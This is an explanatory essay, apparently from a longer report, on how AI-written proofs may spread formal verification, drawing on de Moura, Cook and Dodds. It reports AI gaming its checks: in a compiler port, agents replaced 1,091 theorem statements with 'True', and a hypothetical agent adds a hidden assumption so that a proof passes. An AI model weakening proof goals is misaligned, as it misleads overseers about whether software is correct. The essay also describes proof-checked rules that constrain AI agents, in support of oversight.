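By March, de Moura had added another bottleneck. He told an audience in Minnesota that AI would write code, proofs and even draft specifications, but that a person would still have to read the specification and confirm that it was what they meant (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). He makes that easier by using a slow program that is obviously right as the specification of a fast one. For example, he wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every element of a tree, and asked an AI for a version that would not run out of stack space on deep trees. The AI returned 70 lines, including a proof that both versions always give the same result. For programs like this, little remains of the specification effort that Kleppmann described. More remains when a program's users keep changing their minds, as de Moura told the Peterman Pod is the case with Lean itself.

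### The case against push-button solvers

As part of his claim about platforms, de Moura argues against tools that hand the whole proof to an SMT solver. He created Z3, one of the best-known solvers. He argues that a solver returns only pass or fail, so an AI can't learn from a failure or guide the search. Proofs can also break when someone updates the solver or makes a harmless edit, sometimes just changing "A and B" to "B and A". In Lean, an AI can break a proof into steps and see what remains to be proved after each one.

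ImperialViolet describes the same problem with F*, a verification language that relies on a solver. Regular users develop a "sixth sense" for what the solver will accept and write their code accordingly.

Still, solvers can offer more than "pass or fail". They can often return a counterexample to a false property, which is excellent feedback for an AI. De Moura's objection applies when a property is true but too hard for the solver, which then runs out of time. The two methods can also be combined, as in Sergey's Veil, which uses both a solver and Lean. De Moura's own `grind` borrows heavily from SMT solvers. Speed, at least, is no longer much of a reason to prefer solver-based tools to Lean. Velvet, a verifier built in Lean, used to be about three times slower than Dafny, a popular solver-based tool. After Velvet moved to SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary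 results.

### Whether proved parts make a correct whole

De Moura expects the benefits of verification to grow with the size of a system. Two components can each pass their tests and still fail to work together. If each has a proof against a shared specification, he writes, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction".

A commenter on the programmers' forum Lobsters objected to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* on the grounds that two components can each be proved to meet their own specification and still interact in a way that violates a property of the whole system. The commenter said this is one of the most common ways verified code fails in production. Another reader wondered whether "shared specification" meant a global one that every component refers to.

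The disagreement becomes clearer with a little notation. Say that component A guarantees Q(A), and that component B, which uses A's output, guarantees Q(B) as long as its own assumption P(B) holds. The system as a whole is supposed to have some property G. Separate proofs of A and B are not enough to establish G. Somebody also has to prove that

- Q(A) implies P(B), so that A's output is something B can handle, and
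- Q(A) and Q(B) together imply G.

The zlib theorem shows how the first condition can fail. Suppose a backup program compresses a 3 GB file, and a restore program later calls the decompressor with a maximum output of 1 GB. The restore fails, but every theorem about compression remains true because none applies to data above the limit. Lean can prevent such mistakes if the programmer attaches the assumption to the function. A division function, for instance, can require a proof that the divisor isn't zero, so that no program can call it without one. People used to find these small proofs annoying, but AI can now write them. In the June version of lean-zip, however, the size assumption is attached to the theorem, so a program that ignores it will still compile.

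Compression and encryption, two of the layers de Moura wants to rebuild, can break the second condition even when each is correct. The compressor may return every file intact, and the encryption may hide everything about a message except its length. But if a program compresses messages before encrypting them, an attacker who can insert text into a message can test guesses about a secret elsewhere in it. A correct guess repeats the secret, and the message gets shorter because repeated text compresses well. Attackers can recover the secret piece by piece this way, as the CRIME attack did with encrypted web traffic in 2012. No proof about either component would have revealed the flaw, because the secrecy of the combination is a separate property that someone has to state.

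Components that wait for each other also need extra care. If A's specification requires it to reply once B has replied, and B's requires it to reply once A has, both can meet their specifications and still wait forever.

This all assumes that the proofs are complete. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of Cryspen, found a wrong formula in the specification of a verified cryptographic library. The code was right, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. But the developers had told the tool to accept that proof without checking it, and the project's status page listed the module as verified. Tegmark's team is building tools that display every such gap, with a reason for it.

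So the commenter is right that one cannot "verify each piece independently and know the whole is sound", but de Moura's claim still holds if the shared specification includes the connections between the pieces and the global property. The plan for Signal Shot handles these in separate stages, one for connecting protocols to code and another for composing the protocols.

Composition has worked for Lean's own proof checker, the kernel. In August 2026, AI agents found bugs in the kernel that could have let it accept false proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response. Claude wrote a new kernel in Lean and proved that it accepts only consistent mathematics, given that ordinary set theory is consistent. With AI help, Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO then translated this kernel into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm.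 Because the algorithm is the shared specification for both proofs, the consistency guarantee carries over to the Rust version. Claude worked under Breitner's "heavy supervision", much more than the zlib experiment seems to have needed. The proofs still don't cover the compilers or the runtimes, so de Moura recommends checking important results with both kernels, reasoning that the Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

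## Byron Cook and AWS: proof will spread through cloud services and AI agents

Most of the verified software that de Moura predicts has yet to be built, whereas Byron Cook's forecast starts from proofs that AWS has relied on for years. Cook founded the company's Automated Reasoning Group, named after AWS's usual term for machine-found proof. He expects proof to spread to more of the cloud's own code and to the rules that limit what AI agents may do. Customers don't have to see the proofs in either case, so formal methods would first become mainstream hidden inside products.

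### How proofs got into the cloud

When Cook arrived in 2014, AWS customers could write very flexible access policies, the rules about who may do what with their data, but couldn't tell whether they had got them right. One policy might open a folder only to accountants, while another opened it to everyone on the office network, including guests. Cook's group defined in logic what every policy means and built a tool, IAM Access Analyzer, to answer questions such as whether anyone outside the company can read the folder. AWS says the tool's engine, Zelkova, relies on SMT solving.

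Customers then asked how they could know that AWS itself read their policies that way. So the group proved that the program that allows or refuses each request follows the first tool's definition. That definition served as the specification for the new proof, a small example of the shared specifications that de Moura wants. Cook said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast in December 2025 that verified parts of AWS are growing until they "start to touch".

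Another tool analyzes virtual networks the way Access Analyzer analyzes policies. Cook's group has also proved properties of AWS's cryptography, its storage and the software that separates customers who share a machine. Cook's colleagues used Isabelle to prove properties of the newest such software, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes proofs of the engine's key components with a different tool.

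In *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI*, Young (2026) reports from a talk Cook gave at Columbia University in April that the proofs underpin nearly all of AWS, since every AWS service depends on parts like these. The AWS code that relies on these parts may not have a proof itself, and the proofs guarantee even less about the programs that customers run on AWS. For example, a photo-sharing site can use verified encryption and still show private pictures to the wrong people.

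At Columbia, Cook also said that this work had "added many zeros to the checks" that companies pay AWS. In *Can We Trust AI?*, a podcast by the venture-capital firm Madrona, he recalled financial companies telling Amazon's leaders that they were moving far more of their computing to AWS because of the proofs. The next market is agents, which Cook's boss hopes will be a "multibillion-dollar business", according to Kognitos' *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*, a repost of a Fast Company profile.

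So Cook is predicting the success of something his employer sells. But the sales also support his prediction, because a bank that chooses its cloud provider partly for its proofs gives the provider a reason to prevent bugs that would otherwise mostly harm users. Cook also writes in *An unexpected discovery* that verified code at AWS often runs faster than the code it replaces, which would be a reason to verify even without such customers.

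### A ladder of proof problems

On *Cognitive Revolution*, Cook ranked proof problems by difficulty, and his ranking shows where language models make a difference.

The easiest programs to verify have no loops. Cook's example is a line of code that launches rockets if some complicated condition holds. A solver has to determine whether any input satisfies that condition. This is hard in principle, because a condition with 300 yes-or-no inputs has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, but solvers are very good at it in practice. Access policies and network settings are also loop-free, and AWS can analyse a customer's in under 20 seconds. In Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026), an interview from May, Cook said that no language model will ever beat the solvers at this job, and that models call the solvers instead.

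Next come programs with loops. Suppose a customer starts one more server every hour and pays a dollar per server per hour:

```c
int servers = 0, cost = 0;
while (another_hour()) {
    servers = servers + 1;
    cost = cost + servers;
}
assert(cost >= 0);
```

The last line states that the bill is never negative. (This assumes the numbers can grow without limit. On a real machine they would eventually overflow, and ruling that out would take another proof.) Nobody knows how many hours the loop will run, so the proof needs an inductive invariant. The obvious candidate, the property cost ≥ 0 itself, is true at the start but fails on the next step of the proof. A solver could return the counterexample servers = −5 and cost = 0, because one more pass makes both −4. The program never reaches that state, but the candidate doesn't exclude it.

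Adding a second fact fixes this. The new invariant is "cost ≥ 0 and servers ≥ 0", and it passes all three checks:

1. At the start, both numbers are 0.
2. If both are at least 0 before a pass, then servers + 1 is at least 0 afterwards, and so is cost + (servers + 1).
3. When the loop ends, the invariant includes cost ≥ 0, which is what the last line requires.

None of these checks contains a loop, so a solver can do them all. The only thing left to find was the invariant "servers ≥ 0", which appears nowhere in the program. Finding this one takes a moment's thought, but invariants were most of the work on seL4's proof.

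The third kind of problem is termination, meaning whether a loop ever stops. A program might work through a queue by repeating `left = left - batch` while `left` is above zero. Proving that it stops requires a ranking function, a whole number that goes down with every pass and can't go down forever. `left` is the obvious choice, but it goes down only if `batch` is at least 1, so the proof also needs an invariant that `batch` is always at least 1. Cook took up termination at Microsoft, after a Windows developer in his carpool kept saying that one thing or another should "eventually" happen, which it may never do if a loop along the way can run forever.

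Concurrency is the hardest. Suppose one thread of a banking program checks that an account holds $100 and then withdraws $100, while a second thread uses the same account. Even if the check and the withdrawal are each indivisible, the second thread can act between them. A technique called rely-guarantee lets people prove things about each thread separately. The proof for the first thread assumes that no other thread lowers the balance, and a separate proof shows that the second thread only makes deposits. If the second thread also makes withdrawals, the separate proof fails, as it should, because the account could be overdrawn.

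Cook's account of who finds the missing piece, before and after language models, comes to this:

| Problem | Missing piece | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | An input that makes the condition true, or a proof that there is none | Solver | Solver |
| Loops | Inductive invariant | Automatic tools in simple cases, otherwise an expert | Model |
| Termination | Ranking function, often with an invariant | Automatic tools in some fields, otherwise an expert | Model |
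| Concurrency | Assumptions about other threads | Usually an expert | Model |

In the last three rows, a solver or proof checker still tests whatever the model proposes. Cook called the invariants and ranking functions that models find "pretty great" but gave no success rate.

### A thousandfold gain for a few people

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that his group once had about five people who could use theorem provers. They now let models search for the proofs, with thousands of jobs running at once. He put the gain at "1000X" for "that small seed of individuals" and estimated that only about 3,000 people in the world specialize in this area.

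He offered no measurement to support the number. One example he likes is the protocol that repairs damaged storage in Aurora, an Amazon database. According to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, one scientist used a language model and Lean to prove it correct "in a fraction of the time" needed for a manual proof. When the magazine asked for figures, de Moura said that verifying such a protocol used to take perhaps ten times as much effort as writing it, but he didn't say how long this proof took.

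Even if a thousandfold gain in proving were real, much of the work would remain. For the hypothetical component from the discussion of Kleppmann, making proof 100 times cheaper cut the total cost about 21-fold, and making it 1,000 times cheaper would cut the total only about 25-fold.

Cook agrees that specification is "by far" the hardest part, and his most sweeping forecasts assume AI will help with that too. He made them in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, published in February 2026 on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels. Cook was asked what software builders should watch in the coming year. He said coding agents and formal proof "will completely change how code is written", and that this was already happening at Amazon. He also said "specification is becoming mainstream", thanks partly to Kiro, a programming tool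 in which developers work out a specification with an AI. Two months earlier, he had made a more testable forecast, answering "yes" when asked whether GPT-6 and Gemini 4 would be basically superhuman at writing secure code on the first try.

Amazon is unusually well suited to such a change. When an agent edits code that already has a proof, engineers can rerun the existing proof tools on the new version, and Cook says that teams with these tools seldom have to withdraw an update. The teams spent up to ten years building them, and few other companies have anything similar. Cook said in December 2025 that even at Amazon, some teams choose not to use formal methods because they face less serious threats.

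### Three hours of an engineer's time

Cook's colleague Marc Brooker doubts that most software will ever have a formal specification, but his work provides the most concrete support for Cook. At the end of November he published a small library that uses leases, which are locks that expire after a set time, to let programs on different machines take turns. Brooker (2026), in *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, says the library took about three hours of his time and a day of Kiro's. He hasn't read any of the implementation, but he expects it to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else he has written in 30 years.

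Proof is one of about a dozen methods Brooker used. Aeneas translated the core of the Rust code into Lean, where proofs show that it doesn't crash and handles time limits correctly. Veil explored a model of the protocol with two clients, visiting 10,198,126 states. An inductive invariant then extended the main property, that two clients never both hold a valid lease, to any number of clients. Another proof connects the model to the code. Brooker also ran simulations with injected failures and deliberately broke things to see whether the proofs and tests would fail.

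This comes close to what Kleppmann described, including code that nobody reads. But Brooker has spent years on distributed systems and knew which properties a lease needs, and the guarantees still depend on Aeneas and an SMT solver being right. He also writes that he wouldn't hold most business logic to this standard, though low-level components deserve it because everything built on them inherits their bugs. Cook's "completely" covers much more than low-level components.

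On the same day, AWS announced a product that uses proof to find bugs. *Project C2*, by Brooker and Soonho Kong (2026), reports more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. The system reads a program and its documentation to infer what the program should do, then tries to prove that it does (Wheatley, 2026, *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*). If the proof fails, the system writes a test that triggers the bug in the real program. One of the bugs, in a data store that payment systems use, could have caused customers to be charged twice.

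The test is needed partly because a failed proof may only mean that the prover wasn't good enough, and partly because people are reluctant to accept that a bug is real. Cook says that if you show a suspected bug to three engineers from the team, one will agree and two will say it could never happen, so it takes a working demonstration to settle the question. Project C2, so far open to a limited number of customers, doesn't require them to know anything about proof. They get a list of bugs and suggested fixes, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that there are no other bugs.

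### Rules for agents

Cook thinks agents will need proof because the usual ways of making people follow rules don't work on them. Employees follow rules partly because they fear jail, which doesn't deter agents. Companies could make a person responsible for everything an agent does, but someone reading the output of a thousand agents will miss things. Cook would rather have people write down the limits, such as which countries an agent may not send money to, and have software check every action before the agent takes it.

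AWS sells a version of this called Policy in AgentCore. Customers write rules in a policy language, and according to *Computer Weekly*, AWS uses Lean to prove the language correct. Nobody has to prove anything about the language model inside the agent, even if it is unreliable, as long as the software blocks forbidden actions. *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) reports that at Amazon's annual cloud conference in December 2026, security chief Steve Schmidt promoted another product, AWS Greenlight, as a way to prove how agents behave when attacks unfold in seconds.

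Cook told *Computer Weekly* that the scariest failures are silent ones, in which a gap in the policy lets an agent do something its designers never intended. He said that formal verification eliminates this risk, but that goes too far, because a proof that the agent obeys the policy won't reveal what the policy should have forbidden but didn't. Cook made this point himself on *Cognitive Revolution*, where he said that even if a perfect tool had answered 5,000 questions about a program, the next question might still reveal something terrible.

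### What "up to 99%" measures

Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS released in 2025, apply the same idea to what chatbots tell people. Suppose a company's travel policy says that staff may fly first class on flights of over eight hours if a manager approves. The product works roughly as follows:

1. A language model translates the policy into logic. Here, first class requires that hours > 8 and that a manager has approved.
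2. The software looks for corner cases, such as a flight of exactly eight hours, and describes them in plain language. The policy's owner corrects any result that looks wrong, and the model revises the rules.
3. When an employee uses the chatbot, a model translates the conversation into logic several times, and a theorem prover checks whether the translations are equivalent.
4. If they differ, the chatbot can ask what the employee meant, for example first class or coach.
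5. If they agree, the software tries to prove or disprove the chatbot's answer from the rules.

If the chatbot tells someone they can fly first class because their flight takes 11 hours, the check fails, since the rules also require approval. In *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, Cook (2025) considers it an advantage that such tools can return "I don't know" when the rules don't determine an answer.

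Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". Cook attributes the missing 1% to possible errors in the translation in step 3, and says the proof in step 5 is exact. The figure therefore measures how reliably the product judges a statement, not how often a chatbot's answers are right. "Up to" makes it a best case, and the figure also appears in Cook's interview with Vogels with no test cited to support it.

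Comparing several translations catches only some mistakes, because translations written by the same model can all be wrong in the same way. When an employee types "my boss is fine with it", every translation may record an approval, even if the company requires a signature. If three translations were each wrong one time in ten and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand, but shared errors make this more frequent. The rules can be wrong too, and Cook says customers fairly often find this out once a chatbot starts using them.

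In Runtime's *Old meets new*, Cook says his approach is "orders and orders of magnitude better for energy and cost". That's plausible for the logic, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds, but the checks also need a language model for every translation.

The product shows formal specifications to people who have never seen one. But these specifications cover leave policies and zoning rules, so they provide little evidence about whether ordinary programmers will start specifying their code. Cook's colleague Varun Pant recommends the same order of work to programmers in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (2026), advising them to check what a specification means before generating any code or proof from it.

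### Who wants it badly enough?

One obstacle Cook doesn't expect AI to remove is that people disagree about rules, often without noticing until they have to write them down. The rule "All data at rest is encrypted" leaves open whether a toy cipher from a cereal box counts as encryption, and whether data is at rest if it keeps circulating through a network and never reaches a disk. Cook has spent a lot of his career on shuttle buses between office buildings, trying to get teams to agree on such questions. A model can point out the ambiguity, but somebody still has to decide what the rule means.

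Another obstacle is that questions about programs with loops are mathematically undecidable in general, so no tool, with or without AI, can always answer them correctly. Cook has worked within this limit since his research on program termination, which aimed to make "I don't know" rare enough for the tool to be useful. Better AI models can make that answer even less common.

His last obstacle is the market. He said safety technology tends to make people take more risks, just as they drive faster in safer cars. He once worked for a company that kept device drivers outside the core of its operating system, where their crashes did less damage. Some games ran too slowly that way, so the company moved the drivers into the core and gave up the protection.

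Kathleen Fisher, his fellow guest on *Cognitive Revolution* and the incoming head of the British research agency ARIA, agreed "100%". The host had asked how long a "great rewrite" of the world's insecure software would take, and Fisher said that depended more on motivation than on technology. She compared society to a frog in slowly heating water, since cyberattacks have been getting worse for 20 years without provoking a serious response. Companies and governments did respond before the year 2000, when they found and fixed the software that stored years as two digits. If people went "all in" on software now, she thinks, hardware and human error would account for almost all remaining vulnerabilities "in the not too distant future". She wouldn't predict when people would get serious about it.

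Cook is more hopeful that customers will provide the motivation. He pays extra for phones and computers with a good reputation for security, and he expects the falling cost of proof to bring in teams that couldn't afford it before. His own story about the games weakens this argument, because those customers wanted speed. Banks moved to AWS because they could examine its proofs and had a lot to lose. Most software buyers can't tell a verified product from one that is merely well marketed, so for them Fisher's doubt seems closer to the truth.

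A rewrite might need fewer new specifications than Brooker's doubts suggest, because the old program can serve as the specification for the new one, as in de Moura's tree example. Cook says that proving two programs equivalent is one of the easier tasks in formal methods. But a faithful copy also keeps the old program's mistakes, except those that the new language rules out.

Fisher also wants a good public benchmark for secure, verified code, so that AI companies compete on quality as well as quantity. In November 2026, Amazon released a tool for making such benchmarks. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) describes how the tool turns existing test suites into verification tasks, which can catch buggy solutions that pass the original tests.

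## Mike Dodds and Galois: proofs will become cheap and specifications will not

Cook expects AI to help people write specifications as well as proofs. Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, thinks the difficulty of writing specifications will stop progress. He forecasts that proofs will become easy to produce and that people will quickly verify the few kinds of software whose job they can state exactly, but get no further.

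Dodds left academia for Galois in 2017 and has since been on a lot of sales calls, most of which end without a project. He writes in Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that a client asks what some months and some money would buy, and he has to answer that they would pay for a few definitions. When he suggests four times the time and eight times the money, the client usually doesn't call back. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *What works and doesn't selling formal methods in industry* (Dodds, 2025), he calls these clients rational, because verification costs too much for most projects, and adds that AI "will probably change everything".

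### An old paper in Lean

Dodds was already hopeful about cheap proofs in December 2024, when he described AI in the slides for *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) as a powerful new tool for finding them. But when he tried a few models trained specifically to prove Lean theorems, none of them really helped. In the Galois essay on his 2025 experiment, he explains that proving theorems is only one of five kinds of work in a formalization:

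1. deciding which concepts and theorems the theory needs
2. expressing them in Lean
3. breaking big theorems into smaller ones
4. proving the individual theorems
5. working out why Lean has rejected something

These are hard to separate. Dodds wanted to prove that an operation was associative, meaning that (*a* · *b*) · *c* always equals *a* · (*b* · *c*). The theorem turned out to be false because of a data type he had chosen much earlier. He had to replace the type with finite maps (lookup tables with finitely many entries), then rewrite the definitions and proofs that relied on the old one. A model that only proves theorems can't do that work, so he turned to the coding agent Claude Code.

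Dodds gave it a paper he had written with three colleagues in 2009 on "deny-guarantee" reasoning, which is related to the rely-guarantee technique that Cook uses for concurrent programs. Each thread holds permissions that control what it may do, so in the banking example a thread would need permission to withdraw money. Fifteen years later, Dodds had forgotten almost all the details.

He asked Claude to write a plan for the formalization and then acted as its project manager, sending it from one stage to the next. Claude first stated each theorem with a placeholder for the proof and filled in the proof later. Dodds wrote almost no Lean himself. By the time he published the essay, the project was about halfway through the plan and had 2,535 lines of Lean, about 1,232 of them proof. His experience with individual tasks varied a lot:

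| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Claude got a large, complex task right on the first attempt | Rare |
| Claude started in the right direction but needed more rounds with Dodds | Typical |
| Claude got stuck on an error and kept trying similar fixes | Fairly common |
| Claude made a simple mistake, often in syntax, and kept failing to fix it | Fairly rare |
| Claude made a conceptual mistake that caused no error message | Rare |

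The conceptual mistakes took the most time. Claude wrote mistaken explanations into comments in the code and later relied on them. Dodds needed his own experience with theorem provers to step back and see what had gone wrong, which is why he thinks he would have been faster by hand. He also trusts the result less than he would trust an expert's. Lean checks that the theorems follow from the definitions, but at least half of the code consisted of definitions, and only a careful reader can tell whether they match the paper.

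Dodds's forecast was still optimistic, because he was comparing Claude with what existed a year earlier. In 2024, someone who wanted to formalize a paper in Lean could go to graduate school, find an interested expert or give up. Now a $20 subscription could do part of the job, though nobody had designed the product for theorem proving. Dodds had also used it in the crudest way he could think of. Halfway through, he installed a small tool that let Claude look up the state of a proof, and Claude became noticeably better. He expected more gains from running several agents at once and from agents steadily becoming able to finish longer tasks. He concluded that general-purpose AI would make much of his field's clever, careful work obsolete, and that theorem proving would become "cheap, abundant, and automatic".

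A month later, Dodds wrote on Bluesky that he had tried Claude Code on ACL2, a much less common theorem prover that he had never used. In about four hours, he had more than 50 proofs of small and medium-sized theorems, translated from a textbook.

His verdict on speed was soon outdated. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), published five months after his essay, reports that a newer Claude model took about 96 hours to write a 7,800-line proof for one stage of a verified compiler. Experts had needed several months for a closely related proof of 5,300 lines. The model had the older proof as a template, and Paraskevopoulou guided it, but she wrote none of the new proof.

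### What makes a system easy to specify

In July 2025, two months before the Claude essay, Galois published Dodds' *Specifications Don't Exist*, which considers what would follow if proofs became cheap. Dodds separates difficult problems from "merely expensive" ones. If aliens threatened to destroy humanity unless it verified GCC, a widely used C compiler, he bets that people could do it for less than the cost of one phase of Marvel films ($2.2–2.4 billion). If they demanded a verified web browser instead, the problem would be difficult, because nobody would know what to prove.

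Dodds lists five marks of a useful specification. He doesn't go through them for any one system, but they are easy to apply to his two examples:

| Mark | Compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | The machine code must do what the source code says | "Pages should display properly" has no obvious formula |
| Easy to reason about | Programmers can think about the source and ignore the machine code | Many standards and features affect one another |
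| Encapsulated | Source code goes in and machine code comes out | The browser deals with websites, extensions, graphics hardware and a user |
| Broadly agreed upon | Nobody wants a compiler that changes what a program means | Users and advertisers disagree about tracking, for example |
| Stable under change | A new optimization leaves the specification as it was | New features keep adding to what the browser should do |

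Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, reduce the specification of CompCert, the verified C compiler, to a single line. In simplified form, for every C program *p* and every machine-level program *a*,

compile(*p*) = ok *a* ⟹ whatever *a* can be seen to do, *p* allows

as long as *p* avoids operations for which C sets no rules, such as reading past the end of an array. They also show how stable this specification is. They gave the AI model GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to improve a Lean version of the compiler. It added several optimizations, and test programs took 11.7% less time to run than with the original CompCert, though the port itself accounts for some of the difference. The theorem stayed the same throughout.

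Cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read a data format) and microkernels have the same advantages. A cipher is a published mathematical function, so the specification exists before the code. A microkernel does few things and is clearly separated from the programs that run on it. Dodds calls such systems "naturally formalizable" and notes that they are also the field's success stories.

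"Naturally" is a slight overstatement. The one-line theorem depends on a mathematical definition of C, and Dodds mentions in his slides that one highly accurate model of the language took several person-years to build, test and discuss. He concedes in a footnote to the Galois essay that these systems are easy to specify only with tools that took half a century to invent. So the range of things people can specify has grown before, although slowly.

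Most of the systems that clients bring to Galois are hard to specify. When Dodds asks for a specification, he might get two slides or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. If he then reports that the system does something the document rules out, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago. Writing a new specification together goes no better, because it raises questions about situations the client has never considered. Dodds argues that such systems have too many specifications, including manuals, tests, regulations and the team's habits, and that no two of them agree. Engineers can work like this because an informal document, unlike a theorem, can be wrong in places and still be useful.

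### The PDF that doesn't exist

Dodds's best evidence is the PDF format, which should be easy to specify because it has a standard, an association that maintains it, a huge number of examples and many independent programs that read PDFs. Galois spent several years formalizing the format for SafeDocs, a project of the US military research agency DARPA. The company worked closely with the PDF Association, created a language called DaeDaLus for describing data formats, and tested its description of PDF on millions of cases.

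Many PDF files break the standard. If one of them doesn't open, people blame the PDF reader rather than the program that made the file, so every reader tries to repair bad files, and each does it a little differently. Some files in a large collection are clearly good and some are clearly malicious, but Dodds writes that no one can tell how to classify the majority.

A PDF contains an index that lists where each object in the file begins. If the index is wrong, a PDF reader can search for the objects itself, but it may find two versions of the same page and have to choose. A formal specification has no easy way to handle this case. If it required readers to reject the file, most real readers would violate it, and one that complied would fail to open documents that its competitors display. It could describe what readers already do, but they do different things. If it permitted any repair, a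 fraudster could send an invoice that shows one amount to the manager who approves it and another to the clerk who pays it.

Galois ended up with a specification that matched neither the behavior of real PDF readers nor anyone's idea of what a reader should do, and Dodds sees no clear way to a better one. Even a perfect prover that took no effort to use would not have helped, because Galois had no satisfactory specification to prove a reader correct against.

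PDF readers contain parsers, though, and Dodds lists parsers among the naturally formalizable systems. He resolves this in his slides by ranking document formats as harder to specify than cryptography and operating systems. Whether somebody has the authority to settle the rules seems to matter more than the type of software. A bank could accept only PDFs that follow a strict subset of the standard, and a parser for that subset would be a good target for proof. The makers of a general PDF reader would lose users if they did the same.

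### Compilers and kernels first

Dodds predicts, without giving a date, that if proofs become cheap, "we will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, then find that we're stuck." Two projects from autumn 2026 suggest that the first half of this prediction is coming true.

One is the Lean version of CompCert. The original CompCert took about three person-years. Wang and colleagues translated the core of the current version, 149,038 lines of Rocq, into Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents in parallel. The expert sent the agents 1,071 messages, three of which contained technical direction. But because this was a translation, the agents had every definition, theorem and proof from the start.

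The other project had no existing proof to copy. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel on which students practise. Using Claude Code, they took 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and wasn't written with verification in mind. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 per line of kernel code, and exposed 11 bugs. Even if both authors worked full time on all 102 days, they spent only a thirtieth of a person-day per line of kernel code, about a sixteenth of what seL4 took.

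The two kernels' guarantees differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide. The xv6 proof starts from the compiled program and a detailed model of the processor, a more demanding starting point than that of the 2009 seL4 proof. But the xv6 proof does not show that one program can't spy on another, or that the system ever responds.

Verifying "every" compiler and kernel is still a long way off. GCC and Linux are far larger than CompCert and xv6, and they keep changing. Until the easy cases are finished, nobody can say from experience whether the field will get stuck after them.

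### What a failed proof teaches

Automating proofs could also make specifications worse. An audience member raised this worry at Dodds's April 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, according to *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap*, a machine-made summary of the lecture. People often discover what their specification should say while they are trying to prove it. A suspiciously easy theorem may be too weak, and one that can't be proved may not fit the code. Someone who hands the proof to a machine misses both signals.

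Take a function that moves an amount of money from one account to another:

```c
int a = balance[from];
int b = balance[to];
balance[from] = a - amount;
balance[to]   = b + amount;
```

The specification is that the total in all accounts stays the same. A person proving this would find that the subtraction from one account and the addition to the other cancel out, except when `from` and `to` are the same account. In that case, the last line overwrites the balance set by the line before it, so an account with $100 that sends itself $30 ends up with $130.

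The person now has to decide whether such a transfer should do nothing or fail with an error, and may wonder what else the specification leaves out. An AI agent might instead add the assumption that the two accounts differ. The theorem would then be true and the proof would pass, but if nobody noticed the new assumption, customers could still create money.

Mathematicians have similar concerns. In a March 2026 talk, *Is truth futureproof?*, Martens, Tosch and colleagues (2026) distinguish between proofs that convince people that something is true and proofs that help them understand why. They quote Martín Escardó, four of whose PhD students formalized their theses in the proof assistant Agda. Escardó says "formalized" is the wrong description, because the students used Agda as a blackboard to develop and test their ideas. An AI that delivered the finished formalization would have convinced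 readers of the theorems but done little to help the students.

Software companies mostly want to be convinced that their code is correct, so they would lose less if AI wrote the proofs. Dodds also says it is a cliché in the field that people find most bugs while writing the specification, before they prove anything. They would still learn from writing the specification if AI did the proving. But the experts behind seL4 had to change their specification many times during the proof, so they clearly learned something from the proof too.

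In the first round of translation, agents run by Wang and colleagues reduced 1,091 theorem statements to the single word "True", which anyone can prove in one step. Lean accepted the files. A person working through these proofs by hand would quickly have become suspicious. Before the main proof work began, other agents found the problem by comparing the Lean files with the Rocq originals. Despite 11 broad rounds of review, attempts at proof still exposed faulty definitions that the reviewers had missed, so failed proofs remain informative when machines write them. But these agents had a correct original to compare against, and most new software has none. In the bank example, somebody still has to decide what a transfer to oneself should do.

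One remedy is for people to stay involved in the specifications while ignoring the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked roughly this way. They did not have to inspect the proofs, but they were heavily involved in designing the specifications that connect one layer of the system to the next, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. This approach preserves much of the lesson but takes a lot of expert time.

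An engineer with a PhD in the field tried the more extreme division of labour for the software company Tweag (2026), writing only specifications and leaving all the code to a language model. The engineer found the model's ability to write proofs very promising but wasn't convinced that this is a good or efficient way to program. The engineer acknowledges that this was one small experiment, but the result fits the worry better than it fits Kleppmann's picture of code that nobody reads.

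### Properties that need no full specification

Proofs can still be useful outside compilers and kernels, so "stuck" is too strong if it means otherwise. Some useful properties apply to nearly every program. The best known is memory safety, which requires that a program never read or write memory it has no right to use. For example, a browser might discard an image while a script on the page still holds a reference to it. If the browser reuses that memory for something else, the script may be able to read or change data that it should never see. Memory safety forbids this, and specifying it doesn't require anyone to define what a browser is.

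Memory safety has all five of Dodds's marks, even in a browser: it is precise, easy to understand and uncontroversial, it has a clear boundary, and it stays the same when the browser gets a new feature. The Galois essay uses it as an example of a specification because the Rust programming language's compiler already enforces it for most Rust code. For older languages, companies rely on automatic analysis tools. Dodds notes that these tools can handle millions of lines of code and that ordinary engineers can use them, but they miss some bugs and raise false alarms. Proofs that are easy to produce could solve both problems. Anthropic's no-crash proofs are an early example, and Anthropic did not first have to specify everything the libraries do.

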